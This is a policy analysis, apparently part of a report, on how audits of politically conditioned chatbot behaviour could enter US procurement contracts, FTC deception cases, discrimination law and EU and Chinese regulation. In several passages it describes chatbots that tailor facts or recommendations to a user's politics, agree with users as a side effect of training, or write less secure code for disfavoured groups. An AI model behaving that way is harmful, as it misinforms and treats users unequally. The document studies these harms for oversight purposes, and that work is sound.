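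In July 2026, the international network of government AI testing bodies published a guide to automated evaluations (NAAIMES, 2026). The guide also excludes how to build a new test and how to interpret the results. It therefore leaves out most of what people dispute in a political audit, including which questions to ask, which answers count as balanced and how large a gap is unfair.

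## How audit findings could enter government purchasing

A government that buys AI can write its own definition of political fairness into the contract and stop paying for a model that doesn't meet it. The United States began to do this in July 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). Under the order, federal agencies may buy only language models that developers have built in line with two "Unbiased AI Principles":

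- **Truth-seeking**: the model answers factual questions truthfully, gives priority to accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledges uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality**: the model is a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". Its developers do not intentionally build in partisan judgments, except for judgments that are "prompted by" the user or "readily accessible" to them.

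The order names diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an example of such a dogma. Among other examples, it cites a model that refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. The model's response depended on which race the request was about, and none of the order's examples involves a model that treats users differently. The order covers only what the government buys, on the grounds that the government should be hesitant to regulate how AI models work in the private market.

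### What agencies must ask vendors for

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) gave agencies their instructions in December 2025. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04) repeats the two principles but drops the reference to DEI. Every new solicitation or order for a language model must include terms on complying with the principles. Where practicable, agencies should also add these terms to existing contracts, at the latest before using an option to extend them.

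Agencies must request four things from every vendor:

1. an acceptable use policy
2. a model, system or data card, which typically summarises the training, the known risks and the test scores
3. resources for users, such as tutorials
4. a way for users to send the vendor feedback about outputs that violate the principles, which can be as simple as an email inbox

An agency can ask for more if it needs more assurance, for example because the public will use the model. The additional information includes:

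- training that affects factual accuracy, system prompts, the types of output that filters block, and the use of red teaming
- any development outside the United States, and any changes made to comply with another government's regulations
- the methods and results of the vendor's bias tests, such as tests that use pairs of prompts on political topics
- tools for customising the model, comparing outputs and tracing their sources
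- changes that a reseller or other intermediary has made to the developer's model

Where practicable, agencies should avoid requiring vendors to disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights. Without this data, an agency can still find most unequal treatment from the model's answers, but will have more difficulty tracing the cause.

Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give their own users a way to report outputs that violate the principles. The memorandum exempts AI that contractors use incidentally for administration. It also exempts national security systems, although it encourages agencies to apply the principles to them. Agencies don't have to apply the requirements to models they get under a free, open-source licence, but they should check such models before using them. If one of those models treats users unequally, there may be no vendor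 to correct it. The memorandum expires on December 11, 2027 unless OMB's director extends it, while the executive order has no expiry date.

### The Energy Department's clause

The Department of Energy put the memorandum into practice with *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers dated May 8. The letter applies to purchases in which AI is a predominant function. It excludes management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run most of the department's national laboratories, because the department is still working out how to apply the policy to research.

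The letter comes with a contract clause that is more specific than the executive order. Under the clause, a contractor's AI system must not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" in its default behaviour, which covers every response "absent a user's explicit request for a particular perspective".

The contractor must also test for political bias, using methods such as prompt pairs where feasible, and give the department a summary of the results on request. It must recheck compliance every year, provide features for logging and auditing conversations, and give advance notice of changes likely to affect neutrality. The information covered by these terms, particularly the logs, could be very useful to an auditor, but only the department has a right to it.

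### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) has wider influence because it manages contracts that other agencies use to buy commercial products. It published two drafts of an AI clause before the final version. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares the drafts, and *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the final text.

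| Version | What the contractor had to do | Liability for the cost of removing the model after termination |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 draft | Make "commercial efforts" to ensure that the model follows the two principles | No preset cap |
| June 2026 draft | Ensure that it does | A cap set by the contracting officer |
| Final clause | Make "reasonable efforts" to have the model prioritise accuracy and objectivity | 25% of the affected order |

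The final clause took effect on October 19, 2026. According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), GSA planned to include it in a November 6 update to its Multiple Award Schedule, a large set of standing contracts for commercial products and services. The clause is a "class deviation", which GSA can use immediately and keep in force until the agency withdraws it or replaces it through formal rulemaking.

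Companies had objected strongly to the June draft. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the critics. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement argued in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that most contractors only use or integrate another company's model, so they cannot guarantee its neutrality or hand over bias tests that the developer keeps private. This is a reasonable objection to making resellers liable for a model's training, but they can still test the product they sell.

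GSA then removed most references to the "unbiased AI principles", along with the ban on embedding partisan judgments. However, the government can still run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factors it chooses, so it can test for much more than the contractor has promised. It can also suspend use of a model at any time. Contractors must report within seven days any material change that materially increases bias, but a contractor that never compares answers across users will not know when its model has started to treat them more unequally.

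Under both drafts, GSA could test without warning and keep its benchmarks secret unless it cited biased AI as grounds for action against the contractor. ACT (2026), a trade group, asked GSA to give contractors a fixed, high-level description of the benchmarks when they sign. That seems a sensible compromise, because keeping the questions secret stops developers from training models to pass them, while contractors still need to know how bias is defined to tell what to fix. Officials could also change an unpublished definition to suit the party in power, a risk in addition to the constitutional objections to official neutrality tests.

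### Whether the rules cover adaptation that nobody requested

Suppose a federal employee asks a chatbot whether the United States should raise tariffs, and the chatbot's answer depends on the employee's politics. If the employee asked for the conservative case, the exception in the executive order clearly applies, because the employee prompted the slant.

The exception is harder to apply if the employee mentioned being a Republican and then asked a neutral question. A vendor could argue that the employee's own words prompted the slant, but then almost any remark that changed an answer would excuse the change. "Prompted" more plausibly means that the user asked for the slant. The vendor's argument is even weaker if the model guessed the employee's politics from a job title or an old conversation.

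Silent adaptation isn't "readily accessible" in the ordinary sense either, because the employee can't see the different answer a Democrat would have received. However, the order directed OMB to let vendors meet the transparency part of the neutrality principle by disclosing documents such as system prompts, specifications and test results. A company that stated that its chatbot adapts political recommendations to each user might therefore comply, even if few users read the statement.

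The word "intentionally" is a bigger obstacle. If a model learned to agree with users as a side effect of preference training, its developer did not intentionally build in a partisan judgment. The ban on manipulating answers in favour of dogmas doesn't mention intent, but a vendor could reply that a model that agrees with everyone favours no particular dogma.

The truth-seeking principle avoids these problems because it has no exception for prompted answers and does not depend on intent. If a chatbot tells Republicans that foreign exporters pay most of a tariff and tells Democrats that American importers do, it has misinformed one group. The principle is much less useful when the answers differ only in their recommendations.

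No agency or court appears to have ruled on any of this. The table shows how the wording seems to apply to four possible findings.

| Audit finding | Executive order and M-26-04 | Energy Department clause | GSA clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts change with the user's party | Violates truth-seeking | Violates truth-seeking | Evidence that efforts at accuracy fell short |
| Recommendation changes after the user names a party | Unclear, because of "prompted" and "intentionally" | Probably a violation, since naming a party is not an explicit request | The government could treat it as unsolicited ideological content |
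| Recommendation changes with politics inferred from memory | Hard to excuse as prompted, but intent is still an issue | Probably a violation | The government could treat it as unsolicited ideological content |
| One party's supporters get less secure code | Not clearly covered | Arguably disfavours a party | The government could test for it as bias |

The Energy Department's wording suits audits best because it makes compliance depend on what the user requested and what the system did by default. It would suit them better if it stated that a party label, a stored memory or an inferred identity doesn't count as a request for a political perspective.

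### What vendor documents can reveal

The four mandatory items would almost never reveal a difference in how a model treats different users. An acceptable use policy sets out what users may do, and tutorials explain how to use the product. A model card usually gives average scores, which can hide such a difference.

User reports have a similar weakness. Suppose a chatbot leaves an important cost out of 27% of its answers to Democrats and 19% of its answers to Republicans. A user who gets an incomplete answer can't see how often the other party gets one. Even if 100 people from each party used the chatbot once and everyone affected complained, the agency would receive 46 complaints and couldn't detect the political gap without knowing each person's party.

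Some of the additional information would help more. A system prompt could reveal an instruction to adapt to the user's politics, but not a tendency the model learned in training. Tests with political prompt pairs usually compare opposing requests, as in Anthropic's even-handedness test, so their results would miss differences in how a model treats users who make the same request.

Agencies could fill this gap under the current rules. M-26-04 lets them ask for the results and methods of a vendor's bias tests, and the Energy Department can approve the tests its contractors run. In either case, the agency could ask for paired comparisons with a no-cue baseline and separate refusal rates for each identity cue. Vendors would not have to reveal their models' weights, and resellers could run the tests themselves.

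### From an outside report to a contract remedy

Suppose an independent auditor finds that a popular chatbot app often leaves the cost to taxpayers out of its answers about wind subsidies, and more often when the user has mentioned being a Democrat. Suppose also that the Energy Department has bought the model behind the app from a reseller, for an assistant that its staff use.

The auditor has no formal way to start a case. M-26-04 requires a reporting process for agency users, not for outside researchers, and the executive order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court. But the auditor can still send the finding to the department's contracting officer or chief AI officer. The department is more likely to act if the report gives enough detail for its staff to repeat the test.

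The department should repeat the test on its own version of the product, since apps and APIs can behave differently. It can use invented users to avoid recording its employees' politics. If the gap came from a memory feature that the staff assistant lacks, the gap should disappear in the repeat test, and the department would have no reason to act against the contractor.

Suppose instead that the assistant omits the cost in 27% of 1,000 conversations with invented Democrats and 19% of 1,000 with invented Republicans. If the conversations are independent, the 95% interval for the 8-point gap is about 4 to 12 points. The whole interval is above 3 points, the largest gap the department had decided beforehand to treat as negligible, so the department has good evidence of a breach and can send the reseller a written notice.

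The reseller might reply that the model judge misread the answers, that one party's cue was worded more strongly, or that the users had prompted the difference. The reseller needs to see the requests and answers to check these objections. It may also say that only the developer can fix the model. OMB notes that what an agency can obtain through a reseller depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate.

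The Energy Department's clause gives the contractor a set period to correct the problem at its own expense. The quickest remedy might be a line in the system prompt instructing the model to tell every user the costs and benefits of any subsidy. If that fails, the developer may have to retrain the model, or the reseller may have to offer a different one.

The retest should use new questions, so that a fix limited to the original ones doesn't pass. It also needs more conversations than the first test, because showing that a gap is negligible is harder than showing that a large one exists. Suppose the rates are now 20% and 19%. With 1,000 conversations per party, the 90% interval for the gap runs from about −1.9 to +3.9 points, which exceeds the 3-point margin. With 3,000 per party, it is about −0.7 to +2.7, and the model passes. The department should also compare refusal rates, since a model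 that refuses to discuss wind subsidies would never omit their cost.

If the contractor doesn't fix the problem in time, the department can withhold payment for the affected work, suspend the feature or record the failure in the contractor's performance history, which can count against it in later bids. Termination is the last resort, and M-26-04 tells agencies to write contracts that let them terminate for default if a vendor refuses to take corrective action. The executive order also makes the vendor pay to remove the model if it hasn't fixed the problem within a reasonable period. Under GSA's clause, a contractor with a $2 million order would owe at most $500,000 of that cost. An agency has reason to avoid termination because it would lose a tool its staff rely on and would have to test the replacement for the same fault.

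No agency appears to have publicly refused, changed or ended a contract because a model violated the neutrality rules. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* mentions the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic" in early 2026, but that dispute was about how the government could use the company's models, not whether they were politically neutral. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that models comply, because the terms are new, agencies may settle problems privately, and the documents they must request would rarely reveal whether a model treats users differently.

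### Chinese models

The US government has already tested Chinese models for political content. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models it used for comparison.

That result concerns truthfulness, so it is relevant to the truth-seeking principle. It compares different models, not the answers that different users get from the same model. CrowdStrike's disputed finding that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code for groups Beijing disfavours is closer to politically conditioned behaviour. Neither result is enough for a contract remedy, because an agency would still have to show that the product it bought had the same fault.

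The purchasing rules also cover a model's origin. Under M-26-04, agencies can ask whether any training took place abroad and whether the vendor changed the model to comply with foreign regulations. GSA's clause contains requirements on foreign control, and Will reports that prime contractors don't have to pass these on to suppliers of fully open models, whose code, data and weights are all public. The exemption doesn't apply to models with only their weights public, so it excludes DeepSeek-R1, whose developer has not released its training data.

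Pullin and colleagues report that GSA's March draft would have barred contractors from using any foreign AI system, including components that non-US entities had made, developed or controlled. The June draft only required contractors to maximise their use of models that met American criteria for jurisdiction and control. A ban based on origin is easier to apply than a neutrality test because nobody has to measure the model's behaviour, and it could address security concerns that a political audit would miss. But it would be a crude way to ensure equal political treatment, because it would exclude Chinese models that had passed a paired comparison and could still allow American models that treat Republicans and Democrats differently.

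## How audit findings could enter regulation

A government that buys a chatbot can write its own terms, but a regulator can act only if a company has broken a law. Neither the United States nor the European Union appears to have a law that expressly requires chatbots to treat users equally whatever their politics. A regulator acting on an audit finding therefore has to rely on a law written for another purpose.

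| Legal route | What an audit could show | What else the case would need |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer deception | The product doesn't match the company's claim | Evidence of what the claim meant to consumers and that it mattered to them |
| Discrimination | A user got worse service because of their politics | A law that protects political affiliation and covers chatbots |
| Duties to assess and disclose risk | The company missed or ignored a serious difference in treatment | A duty broad enough to include political treatment |

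### Consumer deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices under Section 5 of the FTC Act. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) sets out the test for deception that the agency has used since 1984. A company's claim, omission or practice must be likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, and it must be material, meaning that it could affect the consumer's decisions. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead.

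Two earlier cases show how test results can support such a claim. Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, but the FTC said independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general text. IntelliVision claimed that its facial recognition software had no gender or racial bias, and the FTC alleged that the company lacked evidence for this. IntelliVision is the closer precedent for a political audit because its claim was about equal performance across groups.

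If a company advertised that its chatbot gives everyone "the same quality of help, whatever their politics", an auditor could disprove the claim with a paired comparison, run in the customer app while the advertisement was current. The FTC could also ask the company for its evidence, which would need to include a test that varied the user's politics. OpenAI's and Anthropic's published tests of political bias don't vary the user's politics. A stated aim, such as objectivity or even-handedness, is harder to disprove, because a company can sincerely pursue an aim and fall short of it.

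### The FTC's proposal of July 2026

The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would extend this approach to companies that never explicitly promised neutrality. The argument has three steps:

1. Companies market AI systems as tools that give the best output their technology and resources allow.
2. Consumers therefore reasonably expect accuracy, and have no reason to expect answers "distorted by undisclosed ideological objectives".
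3. A company that deliberately steers answers towards some other objective, without making that clear, may be deceiving them.

Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* explains that ordinary errors would not count as deception, but deliberate steering could, whatever the motive. The FTC's example is a company that secretly trains a model to distort factual answers to correct what its developers see as "historical injustices". Complying with state law would not excuse such steering. The FTC's main example of such a law is Colorado's revised AI Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, and can make companies liable for discriminatory outcomes.

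A company could protect itself by disclosing its objectives, but Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that a line in the terms of service, or a single notice that later marketing contradicts, might not be enough.

Kevin Moriarty, a former FTC adviser, reads the proposal narrowly. In *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026), he writes that the legal analysis applies to statements about AI models, not statements by them. On his reading, a company could sell an openly left-wing or right-wing chatbot as long as it didn't claim or imply otherwise. He also cites *International Harvester*, in which the FTC declined to treat a pure omission as deceptive because that theory of deception would have had almost no limits.

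The FTC's examples concern a slant in the answers that everyone gets, but its reasoning could also apply to politically conditioned behaviour. Someone who asks whether tariffs raise prices presumably doesn't expect the answer to depend on their party. Deliberate steering would be harder to prove, since the difference between parties could be a side effect of training. The FTC would probably need internal documents showing that the company knew about the difference and chose to keep it.

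The FTC would also need evidence of what consumers expect. Sayyed (2026), in comments published by the think tank TechFreedom, argues that when the meaning of an implied claim isn't evident, the agency's own policy requires outside evidence of how consumers understand it. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) point out in a joint comment that the proposal cites no consumer survey or complaint data.

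An auditor could supply some of this evidence with an experiment. The auditor would randomly assign people to see either the company's real marketing or the same material without the claims about accuracy, then ask whether they expected the chatbot's factual answers to depend on the user's politics. If those who saw the real marketing were more likely to expect the same answer for everyone, the marketing probably created that expectation. If the groups didn't differ, the FTC would have to rely on the weaker argument that merely selling an AI system implies a promise of accuracy.

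The FTC voted 2–0 to publish the proposal, and the official record listed 40 comments by late July. Several civil rights and consumer groups opposed it. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organisations urged the FTC to withdraw it. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* objects to the idea that removing bias from an AI system deceives consumers. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, was more sympathetic to the premise, and its *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) treats the integrity of AI systems as a consumer protection issue.

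The comment period closed on July 31, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version. Even a final statement would only explain how the agency intends to apply existing law. A court would still have to decide whether Section 5 applies this broadly.

### Discrimination law and political affiliation

If an audit finds that a chatbot writes worse code for Republicans, federal discrimination law probably doesn't apply, because it generally doesn't protect customers from political discrimination by private businesses. The Civil Rights Act of 1964, for example, bars hotels and restaurants from discriminating by race, colour, religion or national origin, but not by political affiliation.

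Some local laws go further. The District of Columbia protects political affiliation in public accommodations, a category that includes shops and restaurants, and Seattle protects political ideology. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act doesn't list politics, but the state's supreme court has treated the list as illustrative and described the protected characteristics as including personal beliefs, so a claim of political discrimination under the Act is arguable but far from certain.

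Even where the law protects political affiliation, it may not cover software. In *Freedom Watch v. Google* (2020), a federal appeals court rejected a conservative group's discrimination claim against Google, Facebook, Twitter and Apple because it understood the District of Columbia's law to cover only businesses that operate from a physical place. A chatbot company would probably argue that it is exempt for the same reason.

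According to Moriarty, Colorado's revised AI Act measures discrimination by existing federal and state civil rights laws, so it doesn't in itself make party membership a protected characteristic.

Europe offers more protection on paper. Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination based on political opinion, but the Charter mainly binds EU institutions and national governments when they apply EU law. The EU's directives on equal access to goods and services cover sex and racial or ethnic origin, not politics. Some national laws fill the gap:

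- The Dutch Equal Treatment Act covers political conviction in commercial services.
- France's criminal code makes it an offence to refuse someone a service because of their political opinions.
- Northern Ireland's fair treatment law covers political opinion in the supply of goods and services.

A Northern Irish case shows how courts might use a paired comparison. In *Lee v Ashers Baking Company* (2018), the UK Supreme Court ruled that a Belfast bakery had not discriminated when it refused to make a cake with the words "Support Gay Marriage", because the bakers objected to the message and would have refused it to any customer. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that refuses to write anyone an essay in favour of banning abortion would probably not be discriminating, but one that writes the essay for liberals and refuses it to conservatives might be.

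To win a discrimination case, a claimant would have to show that the chatbot gave worse service on the same request and that the user's politics caused the difference. Some laws would also require intent, which is hard to prove when nobody wrote an instruction to discriminate. US courts are already familiar with paired testing from housing cases. In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), the Supreme Court allowed a Black tester to sue a company that had falsely told her it had no apartments available.

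Because party labels also hint at religion, auditors should test the two separately. Far more laws protect religion than protect politics.

### What the EU requires companies to assess

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and report serious incidents. Systemic risks can include large-scale harm to fundamental rights or to society, so the definition could cover politically conditioned behaviour. But the code of practice that most leading developers use to show compliance concentrates on four other risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

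The code calls for independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions. The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself, appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access through an API or to source code. But the Act gives researchers no general right of access to models, so a university team that wanted to compare answers to left-wing and right-wing users would need the company's permission or have to use ordinary accounts.

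The Act separately classes AI systems intended to influence elections or voting as high-risk. This category is unlikely to cover a general chatbot, because its developer can say it has a different purpose. Providers of systems that are covered can usually check their own compliance without an outside body.

The EU's Digital Services Act is more promising for political audits. It requires the largest online platforms and search engines to assess risks to elections, civic discourse and fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination under Article 21 of the Charter. Article 21 names political opinion, so an auditor could reasonably argue that these assessments should examine whether a service treats users differently because of their politics.

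The companies must also pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor can't charge a fee that depends on the result, and can't have provided related non-audit services in the previous 12 months. Researchers approved by national regulators can request non-public data to study systemic risks.

These duties apply only to services designated by the Commission, which must have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The rules can cover a chatbot inside a designated platform. In January 2026, for example, the Commission opened an investigation into X's use of Grok, although it was prompted by sexualised images, not politics. A stand-alone chatbot needs its own designation. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in late 2025, which is above the user threshold.

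Even if researchers have a right to a company's data, the company may have no record of users' party affiliations. Collecting that information would also raise privacy problems, because EU data protection law treats political opinions as especially sensitive. Logs from the researchers' own test accounts would avoid both problems.

Auditors using this route would have to show that the difference in answers was serious enough to count as a systemic risk, and that the company had failed to assess it or take reasonable steps to reduce it. They would not need to prove that each unequal answer broke the law. A small shift in voting advice to millions of people before an election would more easily count as a systemic risk than a large gap in a rarely used coding tool.

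### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments. On December 3, Reuters reported that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. The six are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns Grok's developer. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

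Whether chatbots treat users differently because of their politics does not appear to be in scope. The announced deadlines concern safety teams, auditors and internal controls, with no mention of political treatment. The January standards could add a test for it, but otherwise an auditor hired to check security procedures would have little reason to run one.

Because the accord is voluntary, a company that missed a deadline would not automatically break the law. But if it told customers that an outside auditor had checked its models when none had, the FTC could treat that as ordinary deception. This would be a much simpler case than one based on an implied promise of political neutrality.

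### China's prescribed political content

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023 and apply to services for the public in mainland China. They require content to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit output that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, damages the country's image or undermines national unity. Services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. During an inspection, providers must explain their training data, labelling rules and algorithms to the authorities.

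A Chinese technical standard from 2024 turns these requirements into a numerical test. Providers must prepare at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model passes if it refuses at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. The questions it should answer include some about China's political system and history, so a model can't pass by refusing everything political.

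Chinese regulators have much of the inside access that independent auditors elsewhere want, but they use it to check for approved content. A chatbot that gave every user the same official account of Tiananmen Square would pass that check, and a paired comparison would show no difference between users. The FTC's proposal, by contrast, would let companies sell a partisan chatbot if they disclosed its aims prominently enough.

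### The free-speech objection

Critics of the FTC's proposal fear it would let the government decide which political answers are acceptable. Public Knowledge and its co-authors compare the proposal to an agency telling newspapers that readers expect the truth, then ordering any paper with an undisclosed ideological aim to change its editing or print a disclaimer. They cite *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court wrote that it is not the government's job "to decide what counts as the right balance of private expression".

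The proposal's examples make this concern more serious. They include "equity" and attempts to correct historical injustices, but no comparable conservative distortion. The three groups also note that a future commission could use the same power against a model's answers on climate change or vaccines.

Arnold & Porter expect the FTC to reply that it is targeting misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment doesn't protect. This reply is strong if a company has made a specific, false claim, but much weaker if the government first infers a promise of neutrality and then decides what neutral answers look like. Courts haven't settled how far the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge declined at an early stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

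Officials can pressure companies without winning a case. In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about chatbots that had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. The letters suggested that such answers might break the state's consumer protection law. A company might change its model to avoid an investigation, even if it expected to win in court.

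There is little evidence so far that such pressure has changed models' answers. In Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, researchers gave seven chatbots two political quizzes in late 2025 and compared the results with an earlier study. Among the mainstream chatbots, only Grok had moved clearly to the right, and on only one quiz. Elon Musk had publicly promised to change Grok's answers, so its owner's views are a likelier explanation than government pressure. However, the test predates the FTC's proposal, and a quiz could miss subtler changes.

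### Whether disclosure and several auditors avoid the problem

The government could respond to the free-speech objection by requiring companies to disclose facts and leaving the judgment to independent auditors and the public. Public Knowledge and its co-authors support a version of this. They suggest that requiring companies to publish model cards or system prompts might survive a constitutional challenge, because US courts sometimes allow the government to compel "purely factual and uncontroversial" commercial disclosures. They also cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported some transparency about system prompts.

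Disclosing system prompts would not expose behaviour that a model learned in training. Detecting that behaviour requires a test, and whoever chooses the test must decide what counts as unequal treatment. Timoneda and Anthropic, for example, disagree about whether a balanced summary is a refusal. A law that required companies to publish "the refusal rate" would have to choose one definition of refusal, and companies could argue that the choice was neither purely factual nor uncontroversial.

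*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) shows that this risk is real. California had required social media companies only to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and extremism, but a federal appeals court found that these requirements probably violated the First Amendment. The three groups accept that current AI benchmarks are too unreliable for a legal mandate, and suggest using them for now to check claims that companies already make.

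Multiple auditors help only if neither the government nor the company controls which results people see. An administration could license only auditors who share its definition of neutrality, and a company could hire five auditors and advertise the most flattering result. A better rule would require auditors to be independent and competent, let them choose their own definition of neutrality, and make companies publish every report they commission. Brookings calls for a shared standard that outside evaluators can use. A shared format for methods and results would make audits easier to compare without forcing auditors to adopt the same definition.

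An official could still cite an unfavourable audit in a threatening letter, but these safeguards would make the threat easier to challenge, because the company could point to the full results and to auditors who had reached different conclusions. The reply therefore answers the objection that regulators would have to issue official verdicts reasonably well, but it is weaker on informal pressure.

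How easily a rule could be defended also depends on the type of finding behind it. A regulator can find that a chatbot gives Democrats and Republicans different answers about abortion without taking a position on abortion, but ordering the company to give everyone the same answer would still interfere with what the chatbot says. A rule that Republican and Democratic users must get equally secure payroll software would be easier to defend, because it would mostly regulate the quality of a service. So far, the evidence of unequal treatment by party is mainly about opinions and recommendations.
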